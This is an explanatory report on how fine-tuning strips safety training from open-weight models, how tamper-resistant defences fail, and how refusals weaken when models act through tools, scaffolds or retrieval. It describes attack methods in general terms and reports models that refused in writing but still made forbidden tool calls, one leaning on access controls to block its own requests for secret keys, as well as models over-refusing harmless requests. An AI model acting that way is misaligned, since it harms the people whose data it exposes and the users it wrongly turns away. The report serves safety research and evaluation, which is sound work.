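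The case for controlling access to data is that the other things an attacker needs are cheap. Maiwald and colleagues trained AI models of proteins with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained without viral proteins improved only about 36% as much as the others at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 at most. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used such filtering to justify releasing weights openly. That justification is weak if an attacker can get the missing data.

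The same result shows a limit of the proposal, because the researchers took their viral proteins from a public database, which rules for new data would not affect. The levels are also based on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for building dangerous models. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict a virus's fitness from genetic sequences alone. They write that the framework will need revision if such models can learn enough from sequences.

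Data may still be easier to protect than software, because an agent can write missing code from a description but can't recover unpublished laboratory measurements. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate a tool when its developer has published only part of the method. The institute expects agents to get better at this, which would make withholding a tool less useful.

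The main objection is that controls would slow legitimate research, especially in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, asks how it would have worked in the outbreak's first days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But somebody would first have to recognise the outbreak and decide to lift them, and data on related viruses might stay restricted in the meantime.

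Delays are also likely in ordinary times. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal. They also want Congress to pay for a shared secure platform, since small laboratories could not afford their own.

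Restrictions would not necessarily make data harder to use than it is now. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes American biological data as already scattered across collections that do not work together, and proposes managed access as part of the remedy. A common system with fast approvals could help researchers who now have to deal with each collection separately, but slow approvals would delay them while attackers kept using whatever was already public.

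## Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike tools, scaffolds and retrieval. A company can use it to teach a model its house style or a language the model knows poorly. It can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, or make the model better at something dangerous.

### How further training changes the weights

Suppose a bank wants a model to answer customers in the bank's own style. Its staff write 500 questions, each with a good reply, and training software works through them in small batches. For each reply, the software calculates how probable the model finds that text. It then works out which way to move each weight to make the text more probable, and moves it a small distance. Over the whole dataset, it tries to reduce the sum of

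−log(probability of the wanted reply, given the question)

A wanted word adds 2.3 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 10%, but only 0.7 at 50%. The sum doesn't measure whether the model keeps what it learned earlier, so changes that make the bank's style more likely may also change how the model responds to a request for a forged passport.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a way to score answers, but people don't have to write examples.

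Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Inkling, a model from the US company Thinking Machines, has 975 billion weights, according to the company's *Inkling* (2026). At two bytes each, the weights alone take up nearly two terabytes, and the software needs more memory to store information about how to change them.

A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Take a single grid W of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all. LoRA trains two thin grids, B (4,096 × 8) and A (8 × 4,096), and the model then uses

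W + BA

in place of W. B and A have 65,536 weights between them, 0.4% as many as W. The drawback is that BA can change the grid's output in at most eight independent directions, where full fine-tuning has no such limit.

A LoRA update that changes each adapted weight matrix along only eight directions can be enough to break a model's safety training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to break the safety training of 21 open-weight models. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how fully a model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its replies were. Full fine-tuning on harmful data produced an average score of 0.82, and LoRA 0.81.

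### Refusals and skill

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, or more capable of fulfilling them. Increasing compliance usually takes much less work, because the knowledge is already in the weights. Increasing capability requires good training material on the subject, or a way to score the model's attempts.

A single test score can mix the effects of removing refusals and adding knowledge. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers gave the company's open-weight model gpt-oss a set of long questions about biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above 20%, the researchers' rough estimate for human experts. These two scores don't show how much of the gain came from new knowledge of biology, so the researchers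 also tested a version trained only to stop refusing.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to help with harmful requests but less capable. When Hossain and colleagues chose training settings only to maximise harmful compliance, one model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model can give little useful help, so the study's main results count only attacks that reduced a model's accuracy by no more than 10% of its original value.

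Fine-tuning on material that looks harmless can also add dangerous skills. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless answers from a safeguarded model could close about 40% of the open-weight model's capability gap in a dangerous area of chemistry.

### Using a company's service or holding the weights

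People can fine-tune Inkling by downloading its full weights from Hugging Face or by using Tinker, Thinking Machines' customisation service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can keep a good deal of control. In OpenAI's 2023 service, for example, customers uploaded their data and chose the number of training passes over it. OpenAI trained the model on its own computers and gave customers access to the result, but never to the weights. The company running such a service can screen the data, add safety examples, test the finished model, put filters around it and close a customer's account, while someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without any of these controls.

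After releasing a model's weights, a developer cannot recall them or see what people do with them. If the developer later fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

Once one capable team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the altered version, anyone else can download it. The size of the biggest models offers some protection, because running and fine-tuning them takes expertise and a lot of computing power. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from leading open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, although such a group could still share its altered version.

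Open weights also have benefits. Some safety research requires direct access to a model's internals, a hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and security teams can adapt a model to their own systems. Tse and colleagues argue that a level of dangerous capability that might be tolerable behind a company's controls can be too high for a model that anyone can change, but they do not argue against open release.

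### What researchers found in 2023

The best-known experiment on this subject is now three years old. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2, whose weights they had downloaded. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. This table shows the percentage of replies with the worst rating, before and after fine-tuning:

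| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly, another harmless set | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents, so a legal threshold based on the amount of fine-tuning would not cover this kind of change.

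The harmless datasets weakened refusals less, but far more people would use them. A school that fine-tuned a model on homework questions might assume that its refusals were still intact, and ordinary use would not show that they had weakened. Refusals about malware and fraud were among those that weakened most. Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may erase some of the effects of earlier training, or that training a model to follow instructions may weaken its tendency to refuse some of them.

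A service can repair part of this damage. When the researchers mixed 100 safety examples into a set of 100 harmful ones, the share of worst-rated replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, 500 safety examples reduced the share from 31.8% to about 20%, and 1,000 did no better. Screening the data also has limits, since some of the data that weakened the model's safety passed every screening tool the researchers tried.

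Newer open-weight models have the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral, five of them with special defences, and every one reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Fine-tuning on harmless data still eroded refusals. Most of these models were small, with up to about 8 billion weights, but in a short follow-up, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter. More safety training before release did not clearly help. Safety-trained Qwen3 models held up slightly better than versions without it, while safety-trained Llama 3 models held up slightly worse.

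Since 2023, the bigger change for models offered through a service is that some developers no longer rely on refusals alone. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable are separate from the model, so fine-tuning the weights would not alter them. A service that applied such classifiers to its customers' fine-tuned models would keep some protection even if those models stopped refusing harmful requests.

### Measuring the safety gap

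Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, proposed a way to measure how much danger a model's safeguards are holding back. They needed to know whether a model would answer dangerous questions and whether its answers would be right. A public set of such questions with correct answers would itself be dangerous, so they measured the two things separately and multiplied them:

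effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The safety gap is the difference between this figure with the safeguards removed and the figure for the released model.

For biology, the compliance rate is the share of 283 questions about biological weapons that the model agreed to answer, as judged by an automated grader. Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on related knowledge that the model answered correctly. The software counted the option with the highest probability under the model as its answer, so a refusal could not lower the score.

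Suppose a model complies with 5% of dangerous requests and answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. Someone then removes its safeguards, which raises its compliance to 95% but lowers its accuracy slightly, to 58%. Its effective dangerous capability is now 0.95 × 0.58, or 55%, an increase of 52 percentage points.

The researchers tested two families of models, Llama 3 with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% and barely changed accuracy. Among the Llama models, accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest.

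The gap therefore widened as the models grew. If the smallest and largest Llama models both had 95% compliance, the figure would rise from 52% for the smallest to 81% for the largest. For the released models, it stayed below 5% at nearly every size. Testing only the released versions would have made a model with 405 billion weights look about as dangerous as one with 1 billion.

The measure is only a rough proxy. The knowledge questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing. With 95% compliance, its effective dangerous capability would be 24%. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero lowers the smallest Llama model's score from 55% to 40% and the largest's from 85% to 80%. On this scale, knowledge doubles between the two models, whereas raw accuracy rises by only about half.

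Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as accurate on the dangerous questions it answers as on harmless ones. If accuracy fell from 58% to 30% on the dangerous questions, the true figure in the example would be about 29%, not 55%. The formula misses other damage too, because fine-tuned models scored 10 to 30 points lower on harmless trivia questions even though their multiple-choice accuracy held up. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed that a model can do very well on biology questions without helping a novice much.

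Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that two model families are too few to support a general rule about size. The models also had only basic safeguards, so the results do not show how wide the gap would be for a model built to resist tampering.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company went further and tried to make the larger of the model's two versions as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, their own data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

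First they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general ability survived. Then they tried to add skill in two areas:

- In biology, they trained the model to use a web browser while it worked on biological problems. They gave it extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, its weakest skill.
- In cybersecurity, they gave it a command line, a browser and 264 hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

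They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They compared the hacking results only with o3.

The biology training raised scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use the browser. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

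The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on the professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model succeeded on the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time poorly, made mistakes with tools and gave up too early, and its training before release had already covered those general skills at length. METR's 2024 experiment with scaffolds had suggested the same.

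Extra computing time did not make the attack work either. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional exercises. An attacker searching copies of public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the danger level called High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

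### How much the test proved

The comparison probably overstated the danger of gpt-oss relative to other open-weight models. OpenAI did not fine-tune those models for harm or give them the same tools, which could have made them more dangerous than the test showed.

The comparison with o3 is harder to judge because it is reassuring only if o3 was safely below High. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, noted that o3 had beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how close either model came to those thresholds.

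METR made 17 recommendations in its review, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent ones. But OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make in 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. The review also excluded better-funded modifiers, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrained the model and then published its own version.

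Wallace and colleagues thought they might not have brought out the model's full capabilities. Their training datasets were fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not add back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out before training. The study is a serious estimate of the worst case in 2025, but a determined attacker with more data could still exceed it.

They also warned against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models. If ten releases in a row each scored three points above the last, each would look like a small step, but the tenth would score 30 points above the starting point.

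### Open-weight models released in 2026

A test like OpenAI's, in which a developer trains its own model for maximum harm and publishes the scores, would matter more today because open-weight models are much stronger. In the cyber tests of 2025, o3 and gpt-oss could not get through a simple simulated network without hints. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are now public, solved 81% of Moonshot's tasks on exploiting real software flaws. Tse and colleagues say developers should treat worst-case tests with harmful fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. It is hard to find a test like OpenAI's for a 2026 model.

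The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested how well Kimi K3 could turn a known software flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Unless testers fine-tune a model first, a result like this applies only to the version they were given, and attackers may be able to get better results by fine-tuning it.

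*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro lost 9.5 points when the company cut hacking material from the model's training. As a rough guess, an attacker who fine-tuned the model on equally good material might recover most of that loss. Collecting the material could be harder than running the training.

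Some developers now release their models in stages. Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines held back the weights of Inkling-Small for testing and had released them by late August, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). A staged release gives the developer time to find problems and others time to fix vulnerable software, but the developer still cannot recall the weights once they are published.

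### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Developers of open-weight models have to build any lasting protection into the weights before release. One defence, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training, checks whether the altered model still refuses, and adjusts the original weights so that the model will refuse more often after the next simulated run. Another, SEAM, tries to arrange the weights so that changes that improve performance on harmful tasks also damage the model's general ability.

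These defences have done poorly in independent tests. The TAR version of one Llama 3 model had a worst-case harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary version. But even before anyone had attacked it, its accuracy on general questions was about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Answers in the wrong format accounted for eight percentage points of that 27-point drop, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability, and some of the reduction in harmfulness may just reflect worse answers.

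Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, and no defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that models protected by TAR or SEAM were also vulnerable to simpler attacks that involved no fine-tuning.

According to a survey that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on new defences have claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred. One likely reason for the gap is that designers test against a few fixed attacks, while an attacker can keep changing the settings. If one setting in 20 breaks a defence, a single try will probably fail, but 40 independent tries have an 87% chance of at least one success (1 −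 0.95^40). Hossain and colleagues used 40 tries for each attack in their main tests.

Some defences may still be useful against accidents. One called CRL lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference against deliberate attacks. Researchers tuned another, Booster, against a short attack that used mostly harmless data, and it cut a Qwen3 model's score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. It failed against a full-strength attack. A developer could reasonably use such a defence to protect well-meaning customers, but not to justify releasing a dangerous model.

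Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, has given longer-lasting protection than training a model to refuse, because removing a model's refusals cannot bring out knowledge it never learned.

Researchers are trying to get the same benefit without giving up the knowledge altogether. One idea is to train a model so that a dangerous skill sits in a separate part, which the developer can leave out of the public release. Another is to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with the developer's authorisation. Tse and colleagues report that the first has worked only in small models and that nobody has demonstrated the second on a leading one. Thinking Machines is offering up to $50,000 in computing credits for research on a third idea, which is to fine-tune a model so that it becomes much better at finding and repairing software flaws but hardly any better at exploiting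 them.

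## Whether safety training holds once a model becomes an agent

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by changing its weights. Refusals may also fail when the weights are unchanged, because the harmful request reaches the model in a different form.

Suppose someone asks a hospital's AI assistant how to get hold of a neighbour's medical file, and the assistant refuses. The same person might tell an agent with access to the records system to fetch the file. The agent's scaffold might split up the job, so that the copy of the model running the search receives only a name and a date of birth, or it might add five web pages about hospital records to the request. The hospital wants a refusal in every case, but its supplier may have tested only whether the model refuses in conversation.

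Researchers have proposed several explanations for such failures and tested each at least in part, though often on small open-weight models. Safety training has consisted mainly of conversations in which the model learns to write a refusal, and a tool call is a different kind of output. When a scaffold splits up a task, the detail that makes the task harmful can get lost. Long inputs may also weaken the effect of the developer's instructions.

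### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each had a version for plain chat and a matching version for a model with tools. They gave both to five open-weight models in a minimal scaffold. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by asking for protected data or leaving a required approval blank. The last column of this table follows from their other figures:

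| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

All five models made fewer unsafe calls on the requests they had refused in chat than on the others. Llama's rate was about half as high on the refused requests, while Qwen's was only slightly lower. Some of the gap between chat and tool use may come from wording, since only the tool versions of the requests named particular tools. Command R's low rates are less reassuring because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

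Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models of February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on harmful requests such as pulling patient records without authorization. With no special safety instructions, Claude made no forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Claude did better mostly because it used tools less often. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

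Sometimes a model refused in writing but made the forbidden tool call anyway. GPT-5.2 did this in 21% of runs. When its instructions encouraged it to use tools freely, 79% of its written refusals came with a forbidden call.

These figures probably overstate the harm, because a model that looked up a record but declined to share it still counted as failing. A narrower measure counts only runs in which the model made a forbidden call and private data appeared in its reply. The failure rates on that measure are still serious, at 11% for Claude and 42% to 57% for the other models.

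The problem was already known from older models. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a test in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the requests. The same model refused those requests in chat.

### Does refusal training carry over to tools?

Training a model to refuse in text can also reduce its harmful tool calls, which would be surprising if the trouble were that safety training consists of conversations. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, and then giving them harmful requests not used in training. The share of those requests that led to a tool call fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B.

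Training on text can therefore carry over to agents, sometimes strongly. But the same method did not work equally well on every model, and each result comes from a single training run.

Gupta and colleagues looked for an explanation in the internal activity of their five models. They identified a pattern, linked to refusal in earlier research, that was stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern was associated with more unsafe tool calls. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The weaker pattern is therefore only part of the explanation.

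Adding agent tasks to safety training is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate either a teacher that carried out tasks safely or one that ignored safety. The models imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. Training on a limited set of tasks may therefore not be enough.

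*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for legitimate requests that an agent could carry out in a dangerous way. The researchers trained models to act safely on such tasks, then trained them further to be helpful. The models kept 84% of the safety gain, although the researchers had expected them to lose most of it.

### When a scaffold divides the work

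The largest experiment on scaffolds and safety scores is by Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. It covered six models: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each answered questions from four safety benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias, using short passages about people.
- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
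- A sycophancy test measures whether a model agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed.
- A mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones.

The models answered questions both directly and through three scaffolds. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the answer, and the original copy could then revise it. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, had separate copies of the model answer them without seeing the original question, and combined the results.

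Across 60,112 scored answers, 75.9% of the direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. On average, ReAct and the critic made almost no difference, while map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

The averages combine very different results. Map-reduce lowered Opus's and DeepSeek's scores by about 15 points each but slightly raised Llama's and Gemini's. On the sycophancy test, Opus resisted the user's opinion 49% of the time when it answered directly and 32% of the time in map-reduce, while Llama's rate rose from 11% to 30%. Among the benchmarks, the TruthfulQA score fell the most, from 83.5% to 64.2%.

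Part of the loss came from a change in the question. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when map-reduce split a question up, the answer options almost never reached the copies working on the parts. The format of a question matters a good deal by itself. When Gringras gave five models the same questions in both forms, open-ended answers scored about 5 points higher than multiple-choice ones on BBQ, 6 higher on TruthfulQA and 20 higher on sycophancy. (A program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open ones, so the scoring may explain some of this.)

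To find out how much of the damage came from the missing options, Gringras put them back into every part of the task for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. This table shows how many answers counted as safe:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
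| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across all five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, about 60%. This is only a rough estimate of how much of the loss was due to the format, because the restored version also told the model to consider the options, which could have helped on its own.

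The scaffold's instructions also mattered. A further experiment changed only these instructions and kept the number of calls to the model the same. Strong instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ in all six models, by between 2 and 22 points, while mild instructions changed it by less than 4 points. Much of the fall came from excess caution rather than increased bias, as models answered that a question could not be settled when the passage contained the answer.

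Only the XSTest and OR-Bench questions directly test refusals, and map-reduce improved the overall score on those by 8 points. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37% of harmless requests in map-reduce, down from 57%. But some models also refused fewer unsafe requests, with Llama's refusal rate falling from 94% to 83%.

None of the benchmarks asked an agent to carry out a harmful task. The ReAct agent had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the question's text, and it used a tool in about a quarter of its runs. ReAct's near-zero effect is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can send money or open medical files. The experiment also did not test whether splitting up a harmful task hides its purpose. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study in which it often did. In more than 90% of the attacks in that study, a series of tool calls that each looked harmless produced a harmful result.

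### Retrieved documents and refusals

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without access to outside information. The table shows how often each model refused one set of harmful requests. In the last column, the scaffold also included instructions to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check the answer afterwards.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web | Open web with safety instructions |
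|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | 94% |

Every model refused less often with retrieval. The safety instructions reversed much of that drop in three models and none of it in the other two. Yu and colleagues concluded that the content of the retrieved pages made little difference, and that having retrieved material in the input was enough to change a model's behaviour.

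In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found a similar pattern with 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual term for a model with retrieval.) Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% when each question came with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Even when all five paragraphs were safe, the rate was 7.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate barely changed. In one case, a model turned a document about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on avoiding pursuit.

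In the comparison, the version with retrieval gave the model documents and also told it to answer using them. That instruction, and not only the documents, may have made the model less likely to refuse. An and colleagues suspected that a request to summarise sources does not resemble the situations in which models learn to refuse.

A follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), separated some of these possibilities by testing five small open-weight models on harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6% of the questions correctly without documents, 41% with the page containing the answer, 4% with pages on the same topic that lacked the answer, and 0.3% with random pages.

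All five models gave their safest answers with the random pages, which is evidence that longer input alone does not weaken refusals. However, the responses often stated that the answer could not be found, which is different from refusing to give it. Pages on the same topic clearly raised the rate of unsafe answers only in Qwen-2.5-7B, which sometimes noted that the documents lacked the answer and then supplied one from memory.

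This seems to conflict with the result for Llama-3-8B and safe documents. One possible reason is that the later study used questions about details in particular articles, which a small model may not know. A model that has stopped refusing could answer a more general question from memory.

The way a model receives a document can also affect how harmful its reply is. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same web pages in different ways and rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The average was 2.47 when the page was already in the input, 2.66 when the model had to fetch it as part of the harmful request, and 2.44 when the model fetched it before receiving the harmful request. The differences are small, but the last was statistically significant in seven of the eight models.

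Relevant pages raised harmfulness even when they argued against the behaviour. Pages with warnings and disclaimers increased harmfulness by an average of 25% compared with no retrieval. Nawal and colleagues report similar patterns in several leading closed models. Retrieval can also lead a model to refuse a harmless request if there is harmful material among the documents, according to *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025).

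The 2026 studies confirm that retrieval can weaken refusals, but most of their evidence comes from small models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models, because asking their test questions would have broken the providers' terms of service and risked a ban. The leading models in the studies of tools and scaffolds date from February 2026 or earlier, so it is uncertain how large the effects are in today's strongest models.

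### Open-weight and closed models in late 2026

More recent evidence on refusals in conversation comes from Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers and governments. In September 2026, it tested six models on 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst performer, an open-weight model, gave offensive help specific enough to act on for 44% of the requests. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

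That is about 800 harmful answers from the open-weight model and fewer than 19 from each of the best two. Part of the difference may come from filters that developers run around their closed models, rather than from training. These counts also don't measure how well the answers would have worked, since an AI judge graded the text.

Each request in the test was a single message, with no tools or follow-up, so the results don't show how the models behave as agents. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, because attackers use models that way. A closed model that gives harmful help in under 1% of single messages might give it more often during a long task, and the gap between open and closed models might also change.

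### Protections that a scaffold can add

Scaffolds can also make a model safer, most easily by adding instructions. When Cartagena and Teixeira told models to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. Gupta and colleagues measured how often models made unsafe calls on requests they had refused in chat. Similar instructions cut that rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

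Stronger protection comes from software that checks each tool call against fixed rules. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a program that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from the results. It reduced the share of runs that leaked private data by 6 to 31 percentage points, with the smallest drop for Claude and the largest for GLM-4.7. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. The program protects people only while it runs, and only against actions its rules cover.

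Such rules also interfere with some legitimate work. Of the test runs where the user asked only for permitted data, 3.8% included a call that the rules classed as forbidden. DeepSeek's rate was 14%, partly because it tended to request more data than it needed.

A model may also rely on protections that do not exist. In one run, Claude recognised that a user was trying to manipulate it, wrote that it should not help get round security measures, and then requested four secret passwords and keys. It reasoned that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The program blocked the requests, but they would have gone through without it.

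Human approval could catch harmful actions that no rule anticipates, but only if the person reads each request. Cartagena and Teixeira did not test it, though their results suggest that the model would keep attempting forbidden calls with approval in place.

### What a conversation score can tell a developer

Safety scores from chat can overstate or understate how safely a model acts with tools. In Gupta and colleagues' study, Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat but acted unsafely on 54% when it had tools, more than twice the share it had not refused. Command R refused fewer requests in chat, 67%, but acted unsafely on only 11% with tools.

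Chat scores may not even rank models correctly by how safely they act as agents. Of the five models, Qwen was the second most likely to refuse in chat but the most likely to act unsafely with tools. Someone choosing a model for an agent by its chat score could easily have picked the least safe one.

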